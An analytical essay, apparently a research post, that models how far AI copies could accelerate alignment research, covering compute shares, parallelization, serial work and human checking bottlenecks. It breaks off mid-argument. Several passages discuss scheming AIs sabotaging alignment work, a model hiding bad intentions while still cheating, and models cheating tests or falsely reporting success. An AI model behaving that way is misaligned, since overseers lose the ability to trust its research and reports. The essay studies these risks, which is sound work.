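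A regulator would have trouble telling whether a company was using that compute for safety, because most projects mix safety and capabilities. The plan therefore requires companies to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies may keep their best code and algorithms out of research they have to publish, which would make that research less relevant to the systems they build. Its modeling also assumes that the 25% for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on them would.

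A 25% share would cut Finnveden's corrected total from 50,000 researcher-years per month to 12,500, and a 5% share would cut it to 2,500. The 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in late 2025 ran on 44% of the company's compute, so 25% would support about 4 million and 5% would support 800,000. Both figures assume that none of the safety compute goes to experiments. If alignment researchers spent half of it on training and testing models, the totals would fall to 2 million and 400,000.

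Spending gives a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year as of the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of that is $10 billion a year. At GPT-5's prices, a task that takes a person an hour costs $1 to $10 in tokens, so $10 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million researcher-years of 2,000 hours each annually. The range is wide, but it includes the 2 million above.

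A company might not be willing to give up that much compute. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens has been growing roughly tenfold a year, about three times as fast as supply, so using copies for alignment work costs the company more and more in lost sales. Finnveden doubted that a developer could go for long without selling access to its models, given what training costs.

Stopping some capabilities work doesn't automatically free compute for alignment either. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training runs OpenAI analyzed, the compute assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. A plan that counts on a pause to supply alignment labor would need a rule about where the compute goes.

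### The parallel discount

So far, the calculation has treated 100 copies as worth exactly 100 times one copy, with no parallel discount. Forecasters usually represent the discount with a power law:

**N parallel workers = one worker N^λ times as fast**

The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. If it is 1, nothing is lost, and if it is 0, extra workers add nothing. At λ = 0.7, 100 copies count as about 25, and at λ = 0.4 they count as about 6. The loss grows with the number of copies:

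| Copies | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 32 | 126 |
| 40,000 | 69 | 200 | 1,670 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 1,000 | 15,800 |

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses an exponent of 0.7 for research and development, and the AI Futures Project's model uses about 0.5 for coding labor. The latter's median estimate was that AI companies' coding tools around the start of 2026 were equivalent to having 1.8 times as many software engineers, which it converts to the same engineers working about 1.3 times as fast. An exponent of 0.4 is near the low end of what forecasters use and seems to come from studies of software engineering, although at least one simpler model uses values as low as 0.1 to 0.3.

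None of these values comes from watching large numbers of AI researchers at work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Project's model, states that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* finds that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's model delays full automation by about five years under the best-guess settings and by two years under the aggressive ones.

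Human researchers also work in parallel, so a fair comparison discounts their numbers too. After setting some aside for experiments, 5% of OpenAI's compute might support 400,000 digital workers. On Finnveden's assumptions about speed, they amount to about 27,000 simulated researchers, each working 15 times as fast as a human. That is 72 times Olson's 373 human researchers. At λ = 0.5, the larger number speeds up alignment research by a factor of 8.5 and the faster work by a factor of 15, so research would go about 127 times as fast as it would with those 373 people unaided. Dividing 400,000 by 373 without discounting for parallel work gives more than 1,000.

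If each researcher's tokens had to come in a single stream, the same chips would run 267,000 researchers at only 1.5 times human speed. Research would then go 40 times as fast instead of 127, even though the total number of researcher-years would be the same. Over exponents from 0.4 to 0.7, the fast workforce speeds up research by a factor of 83 to 298, and the slow one by a factor of 21 to 149. These figures assume that each simulated researcher can do everything a human researcher can, which is not yet true, and that people don't have to supervise the simulated researchers at human speed.

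Forecasters sometimes illustrate this with an imaginary company whose AI workers outnumber its human staff 50 to 1 and work 50 times as fast. At λ = 0.4, the extra workers contribute a factor of about 5, while the extra speed contributes the full factor of 50.

### Should the exponent be constant?

A fixed exponent implies that research can go arbitrarily fast with enough workers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

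Trammell instead proposes a ceiling on how much research labor a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on the field's "parallelization technology", which includes the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. More workers help up to the ceiling, but any beyond it add nothing until the tools improve. If alignment research could use only 10,000 AI copies at once, a company that assigned it a million would gain nothing from the other 990,000, whatever exponent described the returns to the first 10,000.

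AI copies could coordinate much better than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work together on a project, are an early example of such coordination. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of workers research can absorb when AIs take over from humans. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters agrees that AIs should ideally have a different exponent from humans.

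On the other hand, copies of today's models think too much alike. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to train copies to differ more than people do, but at present they differ much less. An exponent estimated from human research could therefore be too low for AI copies, because they coordinate better than people, or too high, because they duplicate each other's ideas.

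Hardly anyone has tried to measure how much additional AI copies contribute to research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and finding the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Alignment would need its own version of the experiment, because its problems often lack a clear score, which probably makes them harder to divide up.

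### Work that has to be done in order

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that spent many years on alignment theory before turning to policy and communications, has made two arguments that large numbers of researchers would not help much. Both were about human researchers, but they apply even more strongly to a plan that relies on millions of AI copies.

Soares argues that alignment needs long stretches of serial thought. In a deliberately simple model, he supposes that the problem takes 1,000 researcher-years. Different people can do 900 of those years at the same time, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people can't shorten a piece. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, losing two of those years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if researchers get all 900 years of divisible work done in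 exchange.

Soares thinks that the indivisible part consists mostly of finding the right concepts. General relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry seem to have required someone to think alone for years. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, and it may take a new generation, trained in those ideas but not attached to them, to find better ones. If alignment has to go through this three times, a few years at the end won't be enough, however many people join. But Soares accepts that many researchers working in parallel could do much of the work of studying how existing AI systems behave.

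This argument is much weaker for fast AI copies than for human researchers. At 15 months of work per month, a copy would finish a 25-year piece in 20 months, and four copies, or four teams, could do the four pieces in parallel. An 18-month window would fall just short, since it allows 22.5 years of serial work. Human researchers would get only 18 months of serial work done in that window.

That reply depends on Finnveden's assumption that an AI can split each second of a researcher's thinking into ten streams, and serial thought is probably hard to split. If the 100 tokens have to come one after another, Soares's 25 years of work would take almost 17 years. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 give a wider range. At 50 tokens per second in a single stream, a task that takes a person an hour needs between 33 minutes and five and a half hours of generation. An AI working around the clock at that pace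 would need about 5 to 46 years to do the same 25 years of work. The reply would be stronger if companies used some of their growing capacity for faster streams, or if models learned to reach the same conclusions in fewer tokens.

Thinking faster also helps less with research that has to wait for experiments. Trammell points out that a training run consists partly of calculations that must follow one another, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. Conceptual work depends less on training runs, so thinking speed should help it more. But someone who thinks for the equivalent of years without testing anything may spend most of that time on a mistake.

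Soares's second argument is that alignment researchers don't "stack": a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time. Each new researcher with a promising vision tends to pursue a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known thinkers, don't speed up each other's research programs, though good assistants might make either of them about twice as fast. If every such vision would succeed after 30 years of work, a hundred researchers each pursuing their own would still need 30 years. Soares has tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction, without success.

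One reply is that most directions probably lead nowhere, and nobody knows which until someone has tried them. More researchers can try more directions in the time available, which makes it more likely that at least one works, though they don't shorten the work that direction requires. If each direction independently has a 1% chance of working, 100 researchers each trying a different one have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

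A lab can't make a second Christiano, but it can put a thousand copies of a model to work on the same vision. Because the copies start with the same intuitions, they should find it easier to work together than Soares's visionaries did, but getting them to explore different approaches is difficult. If the model's intuitions lead all thousand copies to the same wrong approach, the chance of success stays close to 1%.

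## Whether alignment research speeds up as much as capabilities research

The labor multipliers so far come from capabilities research, and the exchange rates for AI copies come from software tasks. Anyone who applies them to alignment assumes that AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up capabilities research.

A natural first guess is that alignment research speeds up as much as capabilities research, because the daily work is similar enough for the same agents to do both. Testing whether a training method makes a model less deceptive is much like testing whether it makes the model better at math. In both cases someone changes the training, runs it and compares the scores.

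The guess can be wrong for two reasons. AI may take over less of an alignment researcher's work than of a capabilities researcher's, which would give alignment a smaller labor multiplier. Even if the labor multipliers are equal, the extra labor may advance one field more than the other. The alignment multiplier, which is how many times faster alignment research advances because of AI, depends on both the labor multiplier and how much the extra labor advances the field.

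### Alignment research may need less compute

Extra labor speeds up a field more if the field depends less on compute. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, with experiment compute unchanged, the speedup is the labor multiplier raised to the labor exponent. If the exponent were 0.5 for capabilities research and 0.8 for alignment research, ten times the labor would make capabilities progress 3.2 times as fast and alignment progress 6.3 times as fast.

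The 0.8 is only an illustration, since there seems to be no published estimate for alignment research, but some forecasters expect a difference in this direction. Redwood Research's February 2026 post *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses handing safety research and strategy over to AIs. Redwood Research expects the work of making this handover safe to benefit more from extra thinking, relative to compute, than capabilities research does. That work should then take up a shrinking share of a company's effort as AI labor becomes plentiful compared with chips.

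A low need for compute could make up for a fairly large shortfall in labor. If capabilities researchers have a labor multiplier of 10 and an exponent of 0.5, alignment researchers with an exponent of 0.8 can keep pace with a labor multiplier of only 4.2.

The high exponent also means that alignment research gains less from additional chips. If labor goes up tenfold and experiment compute threefold, capabilities research goes 5.5 times as fast and alignment research 7.9 times, so alignment's advantage falls from a factor of 2 to 1.4. If compute also went up tenfold, both fields would go ten times as fast and the advantage would disappear.

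Alignment research may also have a growing advantage in how long experiments take. Once models can do most tasks that take a person a week, capabilities researchers will need even longer tasks to check whether a new model is better, and each test will take a while to return a result. They can avoid this in some areas, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text. Alignment researchers already rely on short proxy tests, because they could never give an AI a real chance to seize power just to see whether it would. It is unclear how good these short tests are.

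### Reasons to expect a smaller speedup

Alignment research may speed up less than capabilities research, mainly because it is harder to tell whether it has succeeded. Much capabilities research is what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, where success shows up as a numerical score. For example, researchers can measure whether a training script runs faster. Alignment has fewer such tasks, and Chan and colleagues think safety may be harder to accelerate for this reason. They also point out that AI systems may hide their misbehavior. A model that has become better at hiding it could get the same test results as one that has become safer.

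Alignment research probably also depends more on new ideas than capabilities research does, and at the start of 2026 AI was better at engineering than at insight. Training can narrow that gap, but perhaps not evenly across fields. In mathematics, developers can let a model attempt a problem a huge number of times and reward the rare attempt that is both unusual and correct, which makes the model more inventive. If nobody can reliably tell a brilliant alignment idea from a confused one, the same procedure may reward confused ideas, and poor feedback would then hold back new ideas as well.

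AI has fewer papers and less public code to train on in alignment than in capabilities research. Companies also have less to gain from automating alignment research, although how much they gain varies a lot within the field. An AI that ignores instructions is a worse product, so companies will pay for the parts of alignment that customers notice. Redwood Research expects them to succeed at making AIs follow instructions on short tasks that are easy to check. Companies are more likely to neglect long, open-ended work whose quality is hard to judge.

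Finally, a misaligned AI might sabotage alignment research. A scheming AI, one that pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own goals, could deliberately do poor work on methods for detecting scheming while working normally on capabilities. Developers might still get some useful alignment research out of it, but with more effort.

### A forecast for ten research areas

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) is one of the few attempts to put numbers on these arguments. The author asked in what order different areas of AI research would reach a tenfold speedup from AI, and thinks the order would be much the same for any speedup between twofold and thirtyfold.

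The forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. After skimming papers and reading AI-written reports about the daily work in each area, the author scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning easiest to speed up. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT scored the areas too. The author then averaged the two sets of scores, giving the human scores five-thirds the combined weight of the three models' scores. An area's final score is a weighted average of its seven factors.

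Safety research averages 5.21 and capabilities research 6.45. The table splits the gap of 1.24 by factor, with positive numbers favoring capabilities.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
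| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Low need for compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |

The feedback and compute factors nearly cancel out. Without the feedback factor, the gap would be only 0.08, so the forecast depends heavily on how much poor feedback slows research. Scheming matters less, because the gap would still be 0.94 without it. The author is quite uncertain about the weights, but compute's weight would have to more than double, from 2.5 to 5.4, to close the gap by itself.

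Scores for individual research areas overlap somewhat between the two groups, which the averages don't show. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent, scores highest at 7.35, followed by training efficiency at 7.09. Alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04, just below scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge) at 4.76. Better pre-training algorithms score only 5.37, because compute limits that research so strongly. Three safety areas score higher than that: tests for dangerous capabilities at 5.93, AI control at 5.78 and interpretability at 5.53.

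The two highest-scoring safety areas, tests for dangerous capabilities and AI control, do little to make an AI aligned. The tests show what a model could do, and AI control is meant to prevent harm from a model that may already be misaligned. Without these two areas, the safety average falls to 4.78.

None of these scores is a multiplier, so although safety's average is 81% of the capabilities average, alignment research won't necessarily speed up 81% as much. The order of the areas also doesn't show how much time will pass between their speedups. In the author's example, capabilities research reaches a tenfold speedup in 2030 and alignment research reaches it in 2032. In those two years, capabilities would advance as much as in 20 years at the old pace. The author also accepts that better models might speed up all ten areas at almost the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

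Another problem is that a weighted average lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. Alignment theory gets 2.9 of its 4.04 points from needing almost no compute. But producing many theories with little compute isn't much help if nobody can tell which ones are right.

The forecast also leaves out how well each kind of research divides among parallel workers, where humans slow the work, whether researchers move between areas, and how useful mediocre work is. Thousands of mediocre examples of an AI trying to plant a security hole are valuable for AI control, but the same number of mediocre ideas about pre-training is mostly a nuisance.

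### Three kinds of alignment work

A single multiplier may not suit the whole field. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, recommends tracking empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work separately. The first two are roughly as Carlsmith describes them. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data.

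Cotton-Barratt gives no multipliers, but the descriptions suggest some. Empirical research needs almost the same skills as capabilities research, so its labor multiplier should be similar. Agents already do this research well where good measures exist. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that automated researchers beat experienced humans at reducing failures that have public benchmarks.

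Cotton-Barratt defines empirical research narrowly, though, and counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, even though researchers now do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. So a researcher with "empirical" in their job title may have a good deal of conceptual work to do.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), written in March, predicted that AI would take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. For "formalization", the conceptual work of turning a vague concern into a precise question, its rough estimate was a speedup of only about 2x, with no big jump within 18 months. An example is defining deceptive alignment so exactly that someone could write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. AI can suggest twenty definitions, but a person still has to decide which one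 captures the concern.

Africa expected even less help with judging which research directions matter. These are guesses, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin. They matter because Africa thinks most of the research agendas on the team's list are stuck on formalization. Three of the five agendas explicitly lacked the right precise questions.

Direct alignment work is the hardest to assign a speedup multiplier to. AI could read every example in a training set, or monitor a model throughout its training, which no human team could do. People wouldn't have done most of this checking without AI, so a speedup measured by volume would be enormous but would overstate the gain, as the speed figures in METR's survey tend to do.

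Cotton-Barratt also describes a more ambitious version of direct work, in which an AI that is already fairly well aligned takes part in its own training and considers whether each change makes it more aligned. This would use the AI's full ability. But it would require a good enough AI to start with, and developers would struggle to be sure they had one.

The multipliers for empirical and conceptual research can be combined if each project needs both in fixed proportions:

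**overall labor multiplier = 1 / (empirical share / empirical multiplier + conceptual share / conceptual multiplier)**

The shares are fractions of the researcher's working time before AI. The table uses 6 for empirical research, which is at the upper end of the plausible range for Anthropic, and Africa's 2 for conceptual research. The last column applies the result to the 560 researcher-years of work that Olson's safety staff would do in 18 months without AI.

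| Empirical share of the work | Overall labor multiplier | Researcher-years in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 3,360 |
| 80% | 4.3 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1,680 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 1,290 |

With an even split, the equal-multiplier assumption doubles the estimate. Faster experiments would not make the assumption correct, because the researcher would reach only 4x even if experiments took no time. The Cobb-Douglas form, which lets experiments partly replace thinking, gives 3.5x for the same split instead of 3.0x.

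Researchers could also respond by doing more experiments and less conceptual work, which would raise the average multiplier but may not be an improvement. Cotton-Barratt warns that developers might become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. Optimizing for the best available alignment scores could then lead to worse results than following a best guess about how to train the system.

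Cotton-Barratt thinks good automation of conceptual research would come close to solving the alignment problem, because AIs that do this research well could work out how to automate the rest and how far to trust it. The other two kinds of work mainly serve to keep AI safe enough until then. If this is right, a very large total made up mostly of empirical researcher-years could contain little of the work that matters most.

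### Adding to human research or multiplying it

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a short 2025 essay, describes an additive model of AI help, which matches the copy route, and a multiplicative model, which matches the headcount route.

In the additive picture, solving alignment takes a fixed amount of work, no matter who does it. If human researchers contribute 560 researcher-years and AI copies contribute 150,000, doubling the human contribution raises the total by 0.4%. Human research today would then be almost irrelevant, and it would make more sense to prepare to use future AIs for the work.

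In the multiplicative picture, AIs do most of the research, but people direct it and judge the results. Output is the product of how well those people understand the subject and how much the AIs do, so doubling either one doubles output. The essay suggests that understanding gained now could be worth ten times as much once AI does most of the work. It would also be worth starting on very ambitious ideas early, since the next model is less likely to make them obsolete.

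One objection is that human supervisors won't be the bottleneck for long. Better methods for overseeing AI would let companies use more powerful models at the same level of risk, which would help every research project, while expertise in one problem helps only with that problem. The essay's author replied that nobody can measure "the same level of risk", because experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from 0.0001% to 99%, and that measuring it properly would take fundamental research. The objector didn't expect experts to disagree that much about a particular model in a particular use after thorough testing.

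The multiplicative picture seems closer to how people use AI for difficult questions now. A commenter on the essay reports getting value from language models only on subjects where the commenter almost knows the answer already, because the models often give convincing wrong answers first. Better oversight tools would reduce how much a supervisor has to know, but someone would still have to know enough to tell whether the tools work.

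Capabilities research may fit the additive picture sooner than alignment research, because a score can often replace a supervisor's judgment. The speed of capabilities research would then grow with the number of AI copies, while alignment research would still depend on the understanding of several hundred people. The assumption that both speed up by the same multiplier might be roughly right for today's coding agents but become badly wrong within the window.

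### Training AI for alignment research in particular

Developers could try to raise the alignment multiplier. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests giving safety teams a new model a month before anyone uses it for capabilities research. Developers could also try to train AI to be better at alignment research specifically, but during 2026 safety researchers disagreed about whether this is possible without speeding up capabilities research too.

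Redwood Research argues for trying to develop AIs' alignment research skills early. It wants to hand over safety research to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable AIs are more likely to be scheming and are harder to test. The missing skills may be ones that companies have little reason to develop, such as judgment in messy conceptual questions, philosophy and strategy under uncertainty. If those skills arrive late, developers will have to wait for a model that is more dangerous in other ways, especially because it can do more reasoning without showing it. Developing the skills early would also leave more time for alignment research.

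Critics reply that the same weaknesses hold back capabilities research. An AI that reasons well about questions without a clear right answer would also be better at designing new model architectures and choosing experiments. Past gains have had wider effects than expected. Asking models to think step by step, which looked like a small trick for getting better answers, led to the reasoning models that companies now build. Faster capabilities progress would also leave less time for plans that AI can't speed up much, such as winning political support for a pause.

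The critics also point to a tension in the supporters' position. Supporters think outsiders can improve conceptual reasoning quite easily, because companies have neglected it, but can't do much to speed up capabilities, because companies have already found the easy improvements. These beliefs are hard to reconcile if conceptual reasoning is important for capabilities research.

Supporters answer that the overlap is small. Someone who speaks a rare language could make models much better at that language without making them better at reasoning in English. Company researchers have told one supporter that a philosophy dataset wouldn't help much because it would be too far from what their models are used for. Companies also train their models directly on AI research, so any accidental contribution from philosophy would be tiny in comparison. A company that wanted its models to be more inventive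 at AI research could train them on mathematics and code, where it can check the answers.

This reply works better for some projects than for others. Recording philosophers' discussions as training data, or writing tests of conceptual reasoning, seems unlikely to produce the next big improvement in capabilities. But a new general method for training AI on questions without clear answers might well produce one, and companies would copy it. One critic would reconsider if shown a clear case of researchers improving a narrow skill without a more general method.

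The other main objection is about trust. Current models can be sycophantic and dishonest, and even a highly skilled alignment researcher is of limited use if nobody can rely on what it says. On this view, general progress will supply the skill anyway, but AI that people can trust with the work is scarce. Supporters reply that newer models are already much more helpful with empirical alignment research than models from a year or so earlier, though nobody has solved the trust problem. This reply seems right for labor that people still supervise, but the objection is much stronger for a plan that hands the research over entirely.

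Supporters do worry that, as a side effect, outside work could improve skills that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in the safeguards that AI control relies on. These skills are of little commercial interest and companies aren't training them on purpose, so even a small outside effort could improve them significantly.

For a researcher who splits their time evenly between empirical and conceptual work, raising the conceptual multiplier from 2 to 3 raises the overall multiplier from 3 to 4. Doubling the empirical multiplier from 6 to 12 instead raises it only to 3.4. But if the training that raised the conceptual multiplier also sped up capabilities enough to shorten an 18-month window to 13.5 months, total alignment labor would not increase.

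## How difficult checking lowers the multiplier

Alignment research helps only if someone can tell which results to rely on. Poor feedback was the main reason safety research scored below capabilities research in the ten-area forecast, but some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts the work into three levels by the methods people have for evaluating it.

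Number-go-up tasks are the easiest to check, because a score shows whether the work succeeded. One alignment example is reducing how often a model cheats on coding tasks, which researchers can measure before and after changing its training.

Normal empirical science takes more judgment. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data and what it predicts. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Baker and colleagues trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model hid its intentions but kept cheating. People can disagree about what this means for other models, but more experiments can settle much of the disagreement. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly strong record at this level. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over biologists, since they can look at any part of a model and repeat an experiment at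 computer speed.

Conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, is the hardest work to check. One example is a safety case, an argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith compares this work to philosophy and futurism, where disagreements tend to last. Research is conceptual in this sense because of how people can check it, not how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, even though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Research can become easier to check over time. For example, ideas about deceptive AI were mostly theoretical until models became capable enough for experiments.

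Difficult checking can lower the alignment multiplier in three ways. It takes up human time in every project, it limits how much AI research people can approve in total, and it lets errors through.

### The checking share

The checking share, *h*, is the fraction of the original working time that humans must still spend judging results, and that AI does not speed up. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, 20 of them spent on checking. If AI makes the other 80 hours of work ten times as fast, they shrink to 8, and the project takes 28 hours. That is a speedup of 3.6x instead of 10x. In general, with a labor multiplier of *m* on everything except checking:

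**speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / m)**

If a project takes 100 hours and 20 of them are checking that AI can't speed up, the speedup could not exceed 5x even if AI did the other 80 hours of work instantly.

| Checking share | m = 3 | m = 6 | m = 10 | m = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
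| 50% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a checking share of 20%, raising the labor multiplier from 10 to 100 achieves less than halving the checking share would.

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. Anthropic uses the same term to describe how human code review became a new bottleneck when AI sped up its programming. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the law more broadly to the human judgment needed to specify a task, break it into pieces, check the output and correct mistakes. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but a task twice as large still took twice the effort. The simulations only work out the consequences of Liang's assumptions, so they are not evidence that human effort must grow this way.

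There seems to be no published measurement of the checking share for alignment research. Africa guesses that formalization would speed up only about twofold, which implies a checking share of 44% if the labor multiplier on the rest of the work is 10. The share might be a few percent for a number-go-up task and somewhere in between for an ordinary experiment.

The labor multipliers that forecasters derive from capabilities progress already include the time capabilities researchers spend on checking. If those researchers are six times as fast overall and have a checking share of 5%, the rest of their work must be 8.1 times as fast. An alignment researcher who gets the same help but has a checking share of 20% would be 3.4 times as fast overall. Putting the 6 directly into the formula gives 3.0, which is too low because it counts some of the checking twice.

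The checking share may also rise when AI takes over the work, since AI drafts can be harder to check than a colleague's. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which describes how AI helped settle a question about the machine-learning algorithm AdaBoost, reports that human review took longer than producing the solution with the models, mainly because the models' explanations had gaps and ambiguities. If AI drafts doubled the checking in the 100-hour project from 20 hours to 40, the speedup would fall from 3.6x to 2.1x.

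Better models might write clearer explanations, but they might also give people more to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that these models can produce larger amounts of interconnected material and lead researchers into fields they know less well.

### Review capacity

When AI copies do the research, human checking limits the total output. Suppose 100 people review alignment research full-time, for 1,800 hours a year each. If each reviewer needs 4 hours to check what a human researcher would produce in a week, their combined 180,000 hours are enough to check 45,000 researcher-weeks of work. At 48 working weeks a year, that is about 940 researcher-years of work checked per year, however many copies are running.

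Under the earlier assumptions, 5% of OpenAI's compute might support 400,000 digital workers for alignment. The 100 reviewers could check about 0.2% of what those workers produce. To check everything, they would have to review each researcher-week of work in 34 seconds. Even if all 373 safety staff in Olson's count did nothing but review, they could check only about 3,500 researcher-years of work a year.

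This limit and the ceiling in the table express the same constraint. Four hours of checking per 37.5-hour week of work is a checking share of 10.7%. That share gives a ceiling of 9.4x, and each reviewer can likewise check 9.4 researcher-years of work a year. Applying both limits to one estimate would count the checking twice.

The 940 researcher-years also include work that the reviewers reject. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for how many results people must review to find one valid one when an AI filter discards some of them first:

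**results reviewed per valid result = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))**

Here *p* is the proportion of results that are valid, *R* is the proportion of invalid results that the filter rejects, and *F* is the proportion of valid results that it rejects. If one result in ten is valid and there is no filter, people review ten results for each valid one, so the 100 reviewers would find about 94 researcher-years of valid work a year.

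A company might respond by letting people approve work they have not read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They found that code output had risen in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line had fallen. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

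Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. Work that depends on a piece would stop if nobody could explain it. Auditing a sample would take much less time than reviewing everything. But the audits would test whether people understand the research, and people can understand a result and still be wrong about it.

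### Undetected errors

The calculations so far assume that reviewers catch every error, given enough time. When they don't, some of the accepted work is wrong. Let *e* be the proportion of accepted results that are wrong, and *k* the harm from a wrong result divided by the benefit from a right one. Then, with the benefit of one right result as the unit:

**average value of an accepted result = (1 − e) − k × e**

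If wrong results are useless but harmless, *k* is 0 and a 10% error rate wastes a tenth of the work. If a wrong result does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the same error rate makes the accepted work worth nothing on average. If it does 20 times as much harm, the average result is worth −1.1 times as much as a right one, so producing more research makes things worse.

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect *k* to be higher in alignment than in capabilities research. A company whose capabilities experiment is ruined by an undetected error loses some time and money and tries again, but a company that misses a flaw in a safety case might release a dangerous system and get no second attempt. This doesn't apply to all alignment research, since many wrong results would only waste researchers' time.

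In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps estimate the probability that the next is not scheming.

They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks." A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgment about it is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what a set of honesty tests shows about how a far more capable model will behave. If developers train AI on flawed human judgments, it can learn the flaws, and the people who made those judgments are then unlikely to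 notice the flaws in its research.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has errors too, but give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
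- Copies of a model share the same weights and training data, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide.
- A large volume of research puts reviewers under time pressure and hides connections between results.
- Some arguments about superhuman AI may be too difficult for any human to follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes produce work that only looks right. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, which made the cheating easy to recognize. They couldn't measure an error rate this way on questions nobody can answer yet. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so their argument is mostly a prediction about harder work.

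### Combining evidence that shares a flaw

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Someone who treats the papers as independent will be too confident in the conclusion.

Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each of the ten papers reports a test that a model without hidden goals always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to 0.1%.

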